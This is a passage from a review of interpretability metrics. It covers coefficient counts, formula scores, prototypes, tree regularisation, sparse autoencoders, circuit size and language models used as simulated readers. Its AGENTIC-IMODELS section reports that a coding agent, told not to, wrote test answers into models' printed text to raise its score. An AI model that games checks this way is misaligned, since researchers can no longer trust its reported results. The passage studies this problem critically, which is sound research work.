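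Some evidence therefore supports using the number of coefficients as a proxy for simulatability, but not for how well people use a model to make decisions. Whether people see the coefficients also matters. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw eight coefficients were worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own estimates were the least accurate and the furthest from those predictions. A designer who has to use eight features may do better to hide the coefficients at first.

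These experiments compared only two sizes, so they can't show how much harm each additional coefficient does. The researchers also rounded the coefficients to make them easier to read. Multiplying by 350 is easier than multiplying by 347.62, but both count as one coefficient.

An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, so the model's size depends on the number and shape of its curves. Molnar and colleagues compared such a model with a sparse linear model on Boston house prices. The additive model used 10 features with an average main-effect complexity of 2.5, and the linear model used 8 features with a complexity of 1. The additive model's squared error was 17.7, compared with 27.4 for the linear model.

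The additive model may not be harder to use. To make a prediction, a reader can find each feature's value on a graph, read off the height of the curve and add up the heights. This takes the same number of steps whether the curve is straight or jagged, and requires no multiplication. The shape matters more for describing a feature's effect in words, because a curve with several turns takes more sentences to describe than a straight line. Main-effect complexity is therefore a more plausible proxy for how easy a model is to describe than for how easy it is to simulate.

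### The size of a formula

The usual measure of size for formulas produced by symbolic regression is the number of variables, constants and operations. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* derives an alternative from an online survey in which 334 people each answered eight questions about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or graph, and half asked how it behaved as one variable changed, such as whether it was always defined.

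The researchers combined the answers for formulas with the same structural counts and multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence. This gave them 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Non-arithmetic operations are those other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as sine. They count as nested when one directly follows another.

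The fitted score can differ greatly from plain size. The formula sin(cos(x)) has a size of 3, with two operations, both non-arithmetic and one nested in the other. Its score is 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. A formula that joins 15 variables and constants with 14 additions and multiplications has a size of 29 and a score of 79.1 − 5.8 − 7.0 = 66.3. The second formula is almost ten times as large as the first but about equally hard by the fitted score.

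On data points left out of the fitting, the score explained about 55% of the variation and had an average error of 26%, so a difference of a few points means little. The participants came mainly from universities and social media, including a forum for people who enjoy mathematics, so someone who has forgotten what a cosine is might find nested functions even harder than the coefficients suggest.

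The fitted score was still useful in a search for formulas on 13 datasets. The search that used it found formulas that were as accurate as, or significantly more accurate than, those from a search that minimised size, at the same position on the Pareto front. The researchers describe these formulas only as "arguably more interpretable".

An earlier study, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), also found that size alone did not determine how easy an expression was to interpret. Participants copied out 25 expressions and rated how easy each was to interpret. They gave longer and nested expressions worse ratings, but they also rated expressions of the same length differently. Expressions were easier to interpret when they had a small number of compact blocks, which fits the idea that people read in chunks.

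### The number of prototypes

A prototype model explains a prediction by pointing to similar cases. For example, it might show a doctor that a patient resembles three earlier patients who had pneumonia. Counting the prototypes doesn't fully measure the model's size, because each one can contain any amount of information. Ten patients give a reader 50 values to look at if each has 5 recorded features, and 5,000 if each has 500.

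Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that complete examples can overwhelm readers when the data have many columns. They recommend prototypical parts, which keep only the few features that together form a recognisable concept. Their example is a luxury property, which has an area of at least 250 square metres, is no more than 2 kilometres from the centre, and was built in 2020 or later.

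This looks much like a rule with three tests. One could measure it by rule length, or count it as a single chunk if the reader already has the concept of a luxury property. Prototypes in this form are closer to a unit that researchers have tested on people. But a prototype model may also use degrees of similarity, so that a property of 240 square metres still counts as fairly close. The reader then also needs to know how the model calculates closeness, which neither the number of prototypes nor their length includes.

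Karolczak and Stefanowski expect prototypes to make models easier to understand, because psychologists have found that people classify things by comparing them with typical examples. They concede that this benefit is largely unconfirmed in demanding practical settings, and warn that accurate methods often produce too many prototypes for a lay reader. To find a sensible limit, they call for experiments that measure how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time. Prototypes on tabular data still largely lack the kind of evidence that supports a penalty on rules or leaves.

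### Translating models into a common language

If different parts have no common unit, one could translate every model into the same language and measure the translation. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) do this for control policies, which choose an action at every moment, such as firing one of a lunar lander's engines. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large neural networks. The small policies were linear models, trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks.

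A program can ordinarily run any of these policies with a single command that hides the calculation. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, those from the same family almost always got similar scores, even if one had many more parameters than another. They therefore rewrote every policy in plain Python that lists each operation in order. For example, a linear policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by comparisons to find the largest sum.

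They then measured how long the program took to choose an action and the code's size in bytes. The time represents the effort of working out one action, and the size represents the effort of reading the whole policy. This matches Lipton's distinction between the computation behind one prediction and the size of the model.

The two measures can rank the same families differently. Trees ran faster than neural networks because a tree uses only one path at a time, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The family with the best trade-off also varied by task: a neural network did best on the lunar lander task by either measure, and a tree did best on the video game Pong.

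Kohler and colleagues consider the measures valid because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not test the programs on people. One of those studies is Lavrač's article on medical data, which they cite as evidence that people judge trees of different sizes differently. In her account, the specialist preferred larger trees, whereas both measures rate smaller trees as more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues also rejected the scores for ordinary code partly because they contradicted the user studies, so agreement with the same studies is a weak reason to trust the scores for rewritten code.

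A program's size in bytes also depends on details that hardly matter to a reader. Writing a weight as −30.830 instead of −31 makes the program longer. So do descriptive variable names, even though they probably make it easier to understand. People also find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, while a computer does both about as easily.

In *On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model's Interpretability*, Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues (2024) use rules to compare different kinds of models. They want maintenance staff to be able to judge models that estimate the wear of machine parts from vibrations. The user sets two limits for an acceptable rule: the minimum share of a class it must identify correctly, and the maximum share of the cases it covers that may belong to other classes.

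Their example is a tree with seven leaves that sorts 4,720 recordings into five levels of wear. If the user sets both limits to 5%, the rule for one leaf fails because it identifies only 18 of the 1,560 recordings at level 5, or about 1%. The node above it predicts level 4 for 796 recordings and is wrong only on those 18, an error of about 2%, so its rule is acceptable. That rule also has one test fewer than the rules for the two leaves below it. Another leaf covers just 28 recordings and fails for the same reason, and the rule for the node above it is again acceptable. Five rules with two or three tests each can then replace the seven leaves, but they misclassify 46 recordings.

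Gauriat and colleagues also apply the method to an additive neural network they developed. The method makes no assumption about how a model learned, but it requires a set of rules that accounts for all the model's predictions. In their view, ordinary neural networks don't provide one.

The result also depends on what counts as a rule. If every test compares one feature with a threshold, an additive or linear model may need a great many rules and so look needlessly complex. Gauriat and colleagues define a rule more broadly, as any yes-or-no function of some of the features. An inequality such as y > x then counts as one rule with two features, but so does a far more complicated function of the same two features, so the count can miss complexity within a rule.

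### What a common measure would need

A measure that works across model families needs a unit that means the same thing for each one. Seconds and the share of correct answers both qualify, since ten seconds is the same amount of time whether a reader spends it on a tree or a formula. A count of operations doesn't qualify by itself, because people find some operations much harder than others.

Suppose a tree needs 8 comparisons to make a prediction. A linear model with 4 coefficients needs 4 multiplications, 4 additions (one for the constant) and a comparison with a threshold, or 9 steps in all. The step counts are almost equal, but if a comparison takes a person 2 seconds, an addition 4 and a multiplication 10, the tree takes 16 seconds and the linear model 58. These timings are invented, and a calculator would change them, so researchers would have to measure real ones under the conditions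 in which people will use the model.

The measure also has to refer to the same task for each model family. A prediction is easy to work out from a tree because the reader can ignore most of the tree. To find how much the prediction changes when income rises by €1,000, a reader of a linear model needs only one coefficient, while a reader of a tree may have to check many paths. A single ranking of families is therefore unlikely to hold for every task. Barceló and colleagues likewise found that the order of trees and linear models depended on the question.

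Finally, researchers would have to calibrate the measure by testing people on every model family it covers. They could use the method from the survey of formulas, collecting people's answers about many models and then fitting a score that predicts how well people do from the model's structure. If researchers asked the same questions about trees, linear models and prototypes, they could compare the families by the predicted share of correct answers, even though each family would have its own scoring formula.

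Researchers could test the operation count directly by giving people models from different families that require the same number of operations. If the count is a common unit, people should take about as long and make about as many mistakes with each model. Friedler and colleagues came closest to this test, but none of their logistic regressions required the same number of operations as any of their neural networks.

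A hospital that has narrowed its choice to one tree and one linear model can compare them without a universal measure. It can give both models to a few members of staff, ask the same questions about the same patients, and record how long they take and what they answer with each model.

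## Counting parts inside neural networks

People in the operation-count study could work through a neural network on paper because it had only a few units. Most networks have thousands to billions of weights, so a reader learns very little from the total. Researchers have instead counted the tests in a tree that imitates the network, the features active at one moment, or the parts the network needs for one task.

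### Training a network to resemble a short tree

A surrogate tree can be trained on any network's predictions, but for many networks it would be enormous. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore trained the network itself so that a short tree could imitate it. Their method, tree regularisation, works as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of training cases and record its yes-or-no predictions.
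2. Train a decision tree to reproduce these predictions, not the true outcomes, and prune it.
3. Calculate the tree's expected path length over the same cases.
4. Add λ times this length to the network's error, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it affects the total. This doesn't work directly on path length, because a tiny change usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally adds or removes a whole test. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. They trained it on sets of weights, some from recent stages of the main network's training and some random, each paired with the path length of the corresponding tree. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

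They tested the method on records of sepsis and HIV patients and on speech recordings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For sepsis, with average paths of 2 to 10 tests, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than for networks trained with the usual penalties on weight size. The gain for speech was similar, but with paths of 20 to 30 tests.

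Wu and colleagues consider average paths of up to 25 tests short enough to simulate by hand. The timed experiments with animal trees went no further than 7, so they are guessing that readers can follow the longer paths.

Accuracy could still require very long paths. The network needed an average path of 60 tests to predict, with an AUC of 0.88, whether a patient needs mechanical ventilation. Combining it with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that sorts the time steps into a few states, reduced the average to 28. But those 28 tests describe only the network's contribution, so a reader would also have to understand the Markov model.

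### When the tree and the network disagree

The path length is measured on the tree and the reported AUC on the network, so if the two models' predictions often differ, the results combine the simplicity of one model with the accuracy of another.

The trees agreed with the networks in 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. At 81%, the tree gives a different answer from the network for about one patient in five, and someone using the tree can't tell which patients without running the network.

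High agreement between a tree and a network can also be meaningless. Suppose a network predicts death for 10% of patients. A tree with no tests, which always predicts survival, agrees with the network 90% of the time. Its path length is zero, the best possible score for size, but it misses every patient the network predicts will die. Researchers should therefore compare a tree's agreement with that of a tree with no tests, and check agreement separately for the rarer prediction.

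A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees thought the one for ventilation made sense because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was harder to explain, because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. Wu and colleagues treat this as a useful clue about what the network had learned. However, the strange branches could be mistakes in the tree's imitation of the network. When they measured agreement between trees and smaller networks, deaths in hospital had the lowest of all the outcomes, at 81%.

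*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) presents a later version of the method for cases where one tree imitates the whole network badly. It defines regions that people would recognise and encourages the network to resemble a small tree in each. This may improve the imitation, but someone who wants to understand the whole network then has to read several trees, and the average path length doesn't reflect that extra reading.

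### Counting active features

For language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, researchers more often count features. Each layer of the model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the list directly doesn't help much.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable thing, such as the names of colours. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activations from the few features that are active. In its basic form, it learns by minimising

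squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values

The second term is a proxy for the number of active features (L0). Other versions keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero. The trade-off resembles the one in cost-complexity pruning, with active features in place of leaves and reconstruction error in place of wrong predictions.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error if it had a separate feature for every possible input. This is like a rule set with one rule for each patient, where every prediction uses only one rule but the reader learns nothing general.

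Lowering the count can also distort what the features mean. Suppose that one feature responds to mammals and another to pigs. In a text that mentions ten mammals, one of them a pig, the two features are active 11 times. If the first feature instead responds to every mammal except pigs, and the pig feature also carries the information that a pig is a mammal, the total falls to 10 and the reconstruction is just as good. But a person who reads the first feature as "mammal" will be wrong about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. It can leave arbitrary gaps, so that a feature for words starting with S, for example, fails to respond to 5% of them.

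### Whether better counts predict better results

SAEBench tests whether autoencoders with a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction are also more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight measures. Some of these are based on practical tasks, such as removing dangerous biology knowledge from a language model. Another test is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

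A better trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features (L0) did not reliably predict better results. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading types at the same L0, but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features.

The best L0 also depended on the task. Fewer active features often made the features easier to describe, as judged by a language model, while more improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They argue against combining the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

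Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from the SAEBench suite, which he had helped create, and two failed badly. Both measure the effect of removing the features linked to a concept, for example whether a classifier stops using gender to guess someone's profession when the gender features are removed. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoders received more training. On artificial data with known features, one of the tests ranked a perfect solution below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

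Two of the Matryoshka autoencoders' five wins came on these tests. The other three, on absorption, separating facts such as country and language, and detecting concepts, don't depend on them. The finding that the trade-off is an unreliable guide therefore still holds, but with less support. Chanin also found that most of the tests can hardly distinguish autoencoders that differ only slightly, so they can't show whether a small improvement in the count matters.

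More fundamentally, these autoencoders may not do the practical tasks well. Chanin cites studies in which simpler methods detected concepts and steered a model's output better than autoencoders did. In another study he cites, autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including the one in which a language model describes the features.

### Counting the parts of a circuit

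A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to perform a particular task. It can be drawn as nodes joined by edges, and DFKI's catalogue of metrics lists the number of nodes and edges as a size measure for explanations drawn this way.

Circuits in ordinary networks tend to be large and tangled. To get simpler ones, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, in a 2025 OpenAI study titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

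The models were trained on Python code. To measure circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In a circuit, a node is a single neuron or a similarly small component, and an edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes.

To find a circuit, a program gives every node a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average value whatever the input. The program searches for the smallest set of active nodes that keeps the error on the task to a fixed level, usually a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the correct continuation a probability of 86%. The fixed level is needed because the smallest circuit would otherwise be an empty one, just as the smallest tree has no tests.

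At equal overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

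Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

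This is better evidence than the count itself, because people used a circuit to predict behaviour they had not yet seen. But these people had built the models, and they chose these three because the circuits seemed simple.

The count also covers only what a component does for one task. Gao and colleagues report how many edges connect the main components of each circuit to the rest of the model:

| Task | Main components | Edges to the rest of the model |
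|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Closing a nested list | 6 | 283 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 | 100 |

The circuit for closing strings uses 9 of the 41 edges. The other 32 may matter for other inputs, so someone who wants to know everything these four components do has to examine them too. Circuit size is therefore a local measure, like the length of one path through a decision tree.

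Making neural networks sparse has far greater drawbacks than keeping trees small. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

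### Small circuits that the network doesn't use

A search for the smallest circuit may find one that performs the task differently from the full network. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in two of three tasks, but the result was less consistent in the third.

Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model trained on ordinary stories should have a mechanism for this, yet the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. With thousands of nodes to switch off, the program can apparently build a new mechanism from parts of the old ones.

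Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The sentences used for the search always paired people of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times. Many of the circuits that reached the required performance failed almost completely on sentences where both people had the same gender, which the full model completed correctly 81% of the time. A reader who trusted one of these circuits would make wrong predictions about the model, however easy the circuit was to follow.

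The size of a circuit also depends on how the nodes outside it are switched off. Drori set them to zero, which usually produced much smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' method of holding them at their average. With the averaging method, even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. The same task can therefore have a circuit of 10 nodes or 100, and Drori suspects that the larger circuits may describe the model more faithfully.

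These results are evidence against the search method, but not necessarily against sparse models. As with surrogate trees, the count measures a substitute for the network, and a small substitute is useful only if it behaves like the network.

### Units without a settled meaning

A reader already knows what a test such as "over 65" means and can check it against the patient's record. But someone has to find out what a feature or an edge represents before counting it, and it may have no short description.

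Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how often the effect of a single weight can be described. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe what these places had in common. The description counted only if it also held for new text. It did for about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights, which are the edges a circuit count could include, still had no such description. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters and doesn't fully explain what it does.

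Some edges may have no function. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research publication, discusses interference weights, connections that arise because a network squeezes many features into too little space. Two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection. Someone reading the diagram would naturally assume that the connection has a function.

Nodes can also carry more information than a yes or a no. In the circuit for nested lists, the strength of one signal represents how deeply the list is nested. Counting this signal as one node is like counting a whole curve in an additive model as one coefficient.

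The count also depends on how researchers divide the network into units. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be useful units. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features. If so, two equally small circuits for the same behaviour can consist of entirely different parts. The units can also change when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur.

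An experiment with known units shows that counting units may be a poor way to tell whether they are the right ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. They then tried to recover the neurons of one layer with a sparse autoencoder and with a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Both had the correct number of features, 8,192, and the correct number active, 8, so only a comparison with the known neurons could show which was more accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average match with the true neurons was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder.

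Depth can mislead in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes an artificial network that computes its output in several sequential steps. The transcoders, which connect features across several layers, can rewrite this computation as a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output. A researcher who measured the depth of the rewritten version would conclude that the network is simpler than it is.

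Evidence about human readers is also thin. It consists mainly of clinicians' comments on the surrogate trees and researchers' inspections of circuits and neurons from their own models. Timed experiments provide rough estimates for rules and trees, such as a second per rule, but no comparable figure exists for a feature or an edge in a neural network. Researchers could obtain one by timing programmers as they use circuits of 10, 30 and 100 edges to predict how the model would continue new pieces of code. Researchers would then need to compare these predictions with the full model's output, because a circuit that people can follow perfectly may still give the wrong prediction.

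### The case for sparsity

Those who favour sparsity can reply that the alternatives are worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without sparsity there are many equivalent ways to divide activations into features. For example, the activations (3, 3) could be three units of a feature (1, 0) plus three of a feature (0, 1), or three units of a single feature (1, 1). Both descriptions are exact, but if the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together in the data, the second matches that pattern and needs one active feature instead of two. Sparsity gives researchers a reason to prefer one division over another, although too much of it discards information.

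The results for individual weights show that sparser networks also tend to have parts that are easier to describe. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports a similar tendency for two common types of autoencoder, whose features generally scored as less interpretable with 128 active at once than with 32. With the study's own training method, however, the scores were almost the same at both levels. The number of active features is therefore a reasonable guide to interpretability among autoencoders trained in the same way, but a poor one for comparing autoencoders trained by different methods.

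In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao defends weight-sparse models despite their "terrible" training cost, because he values a simple method that guarantees few connections and no interference weights. Limiting active neurons may require less compute. In Korznikov and colleagues' small models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same performance. It is unknown whether this holds for large language models.

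These are good reasons to use sparsity when searching for an explanation, but they don't justify ranking the results by size alone. Drori proposes adding a measure of how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network's computation, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits.

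## Language models as stand-in readers

Tests with people could compare a tree with a formula or a circuit, but they are slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore replace the people with a language model. They give it a written description of a fitted model, ask it what that model would do, and use the share of correct answers as a proxy for interpretability. This avoids the need for a common unit for rules, coefficients and curves, and in principle works for any model that someone can write down.

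The tasks resemble forward and counterfactual simulation, but the evaluation is still function-level because it has no human subjects. The score can stand in for human understanding only if the language model gets its answers from the description and the descriptions that help it also help people.

### Questions about a printed model

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, use this method to design models for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as data analysis. Each of their tests works as follows:

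1. Generate artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature that has no effect.
2. Fit a model to the data and print it as text.
3. Give a language model, usually GPT-4o, only this text and one question.
4. Mark the answer as right or wrong, allowing a small numerical error.

One type of linear model was printed as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. If x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0, the correct prediction is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. In the paper's example, GPT-4o passed three of four questions about this model. It failed to find the value of x₀ that would produce a given prediction, although the equation is enough to work this out.

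The researchers used 43 tests while developing new models and kept another 157 to check those models. The table shows GPT-4o's pass rate on some of the 43 tests, averaged over all the models.

| Question | Passed |
|---|---|
| Which feature matters most? | 97% |
| What does the model predict for this input? | 90% |
| Can the model be computed in 10 operations or fewer? | 81% |
| How much does a one-unit change in a feature change the prediction? | 79% |
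| Which value of a feature gives this prediction? | 25% |
| What does the model predict when 12 features all contribute? | 24% |

One of these questions is itself about the operation count, so the score doesn't avoid counting entirely.

Among known models, the simplest did best on the 157 other tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of them, a tree with 8 leaves passed 66%, and an explainable boosting machine passed 49%. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, had the best predictions of the known models but passed only 17%.

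These figures depend on which language model answers the questions. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, the new scores for 41 models correlated at 0.83 with the originals, but some fell sharply. The score for gradient boosting, a black box made of many trees, dropped from 53% to 15%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed, so some of the original score came from lucky guesses.

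### Searching for models with a higher score

A coding agent then used the score to search for new models. It edited a Python file that defined a model, received the model's results on the 43 tests and its prediction errors on 65 datasets, and tried another idea. Nine such runs produced 467 models.

Many of the new models beat the known ones on accuracy and test score combined. Singh and colleagues measure accuracy by a model's average rank, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. One new model, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and passed 71% of the 157 tests. TabPFN ranked slightly better, at 0.16, while the most interpretable known models ranked between 0.60 and 0.82.

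The instructions told the agent not to write test answers into the models' printed text, but some of the new models included them anyway and scored much lower on the 157 tests that the agent had not seen. After the researchers left out the models with a large drop, the correlation between scores on the two sets of tests was 0.65. Leaving out the worst mismatches tends to raise a correlation, so this figure probably overstates how well the score carries over to new questions.

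A less obvious problem is that a model can print only part of itself. HingeEBM prints a linear equation, but it can also contain bends in the effect of each feature and a boosting machine that corrects the remaining errors. In one example, the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. The model prints

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

If x₂ is −2 and the other features are 0, this equation gives about −3.2, while the true relationship gives −0.6. The parts of the model that aren't printed bring its actual prediction closer to the truth, so a reader who follows the equation correctly gets the wrong answer. The printed text also mislabels the model as "Ridge Regression".

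The tests should penalise such mismatches, but many of them use linear data, where the printed model needs little correction from the hidden parts. Of the ten models the paper highlights, at least four of the five most accurate use a more complex predictor than the one they print. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which has the highest test score of the ten at 80%, prints a short formula but uses gradient boosting when it predicts for many cases at once. As with surrogate trees, the test score then describes the printed model, while the accuracy is that of the model making the predictions.

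The search also found SparseSignedBasisPursuit, a model that doesn't appear to hide anything. It adds up a selection of simple terms, and its only stated simplification is light rounding of the coefficients. It passed 76% of the tests and had a rank of 0.48, better than linear regression on both measures.

### Whether the score predicted later results

Singh and colleagues tried ten of the new models on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. Four AI agents analysed the data, first with standard tools and then with the new models as well. GPT-4o graded the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the experts'.

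| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 |
| Copilot CLI with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 |

The researchers also pointed the agents to two existing packages, to check whether being pointed to any package of models would improve their grades. This changed the two Copilot agents' grades by less than 4% in either direction and raised Codex's by about 3%, compared with 8% for the new models.

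The new package clearly helped, but this doesn't show that the test score predicts how useful a model is. The paper claims a strong correlation between the two but reports later results only for whole packages. The ten models also differed from standard ones in accuracy and in the information they printed. To test the claim, researchers would have to give agents one model at a time, using models with different scores but similar accuracy, and compare the grades. A different language model should do the grading, because GPT-4o also answered the questions that guided most of the search.

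Singh and colleagues tested no people, and they say that it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for humans.

### Simulating a text classifier

Artificial data have the advantage that a language model can't have learned the answers in advance. The language model often could have learned them when the model being explained is an ordinary text classifier, such as one that guesses people's professions from their biographies or judges whether film reviews are positive.

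*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of such classifiers. The explanations describe a classifier through concepts found in its activations, each represented by a few words, such as "attorney", "lawyer" and "counsel". The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions, it also sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. It then has to predict the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without any explanation of those texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A language model that merely solved the task correctly would therefore match the classifier only about half the time.

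They compared the resulting ranking of explanation methods with rankings by eleven other metrics. Seven measured complexity, for example by counting the total number of concepts, the average number active in a text or the number shown in the prompt. The other four measured faithfulness, which is how well the concepts preserve the classifier's activations or outputs. Methods with simpler and more faithful explanations generally made the classifier easier to simulate.

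This gives some support to the complexity counts, but the correlations are based on rankings of about half a dozen methods. They also obscure a clear exception, singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress data. SVD did well on several of the metrics but ranked last overall, below no explanation at all.

The total number of concepts also seems to matter less than the number a reader sees. The researchers tried between 3 and 500 concepts, and the best number was often very high. They suggest this is because the prompt showed only the most important ones.

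When the prompt used the real class names, explanations made no significant difference to the predictions. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the explanations, so they also ran the experiment with anonymous labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. With these labels, explanations clearly improved the predictions. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini ranked the methods similarly.

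### Answers that bypass the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated this suspicion by repeating the *ConSim* experiments with four smaller language models and six datasets. They added two kinds of explanation, importance scores for each word and reasons written in ordinary language. They compared each prompt with the same prompt without the explanation.

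With real class names, concepts raised the score by only about one to three percentage points for three of the four language models, and the other kinds of explanation helped less or not at all. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without.

A prompt that gave the task and the class names, but no examples or explanations, still scored above 70% on several datasets. If the language model matched the classifier on every text the classifier got right, it would also need to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach this score. It may match them because the same texts are ambiguous to both models. A score of 70% could therefore look like evidence for an explanation that was not in the prompt.

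The problem is clearest with the film reviews. Given only the class names, all four language models gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews but agreed with the classifier on only about half, because they were judging the reviews instead of simulating the classifier. Explicitly telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

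The quality of the explanation also made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

Anonymous labels prevent this shortcut, but a method can still do well by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only gave the language model the class name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It contained nothing about how the classifier works, but it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method. Hiding the class names in the explanation wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym could reveal the same thing.

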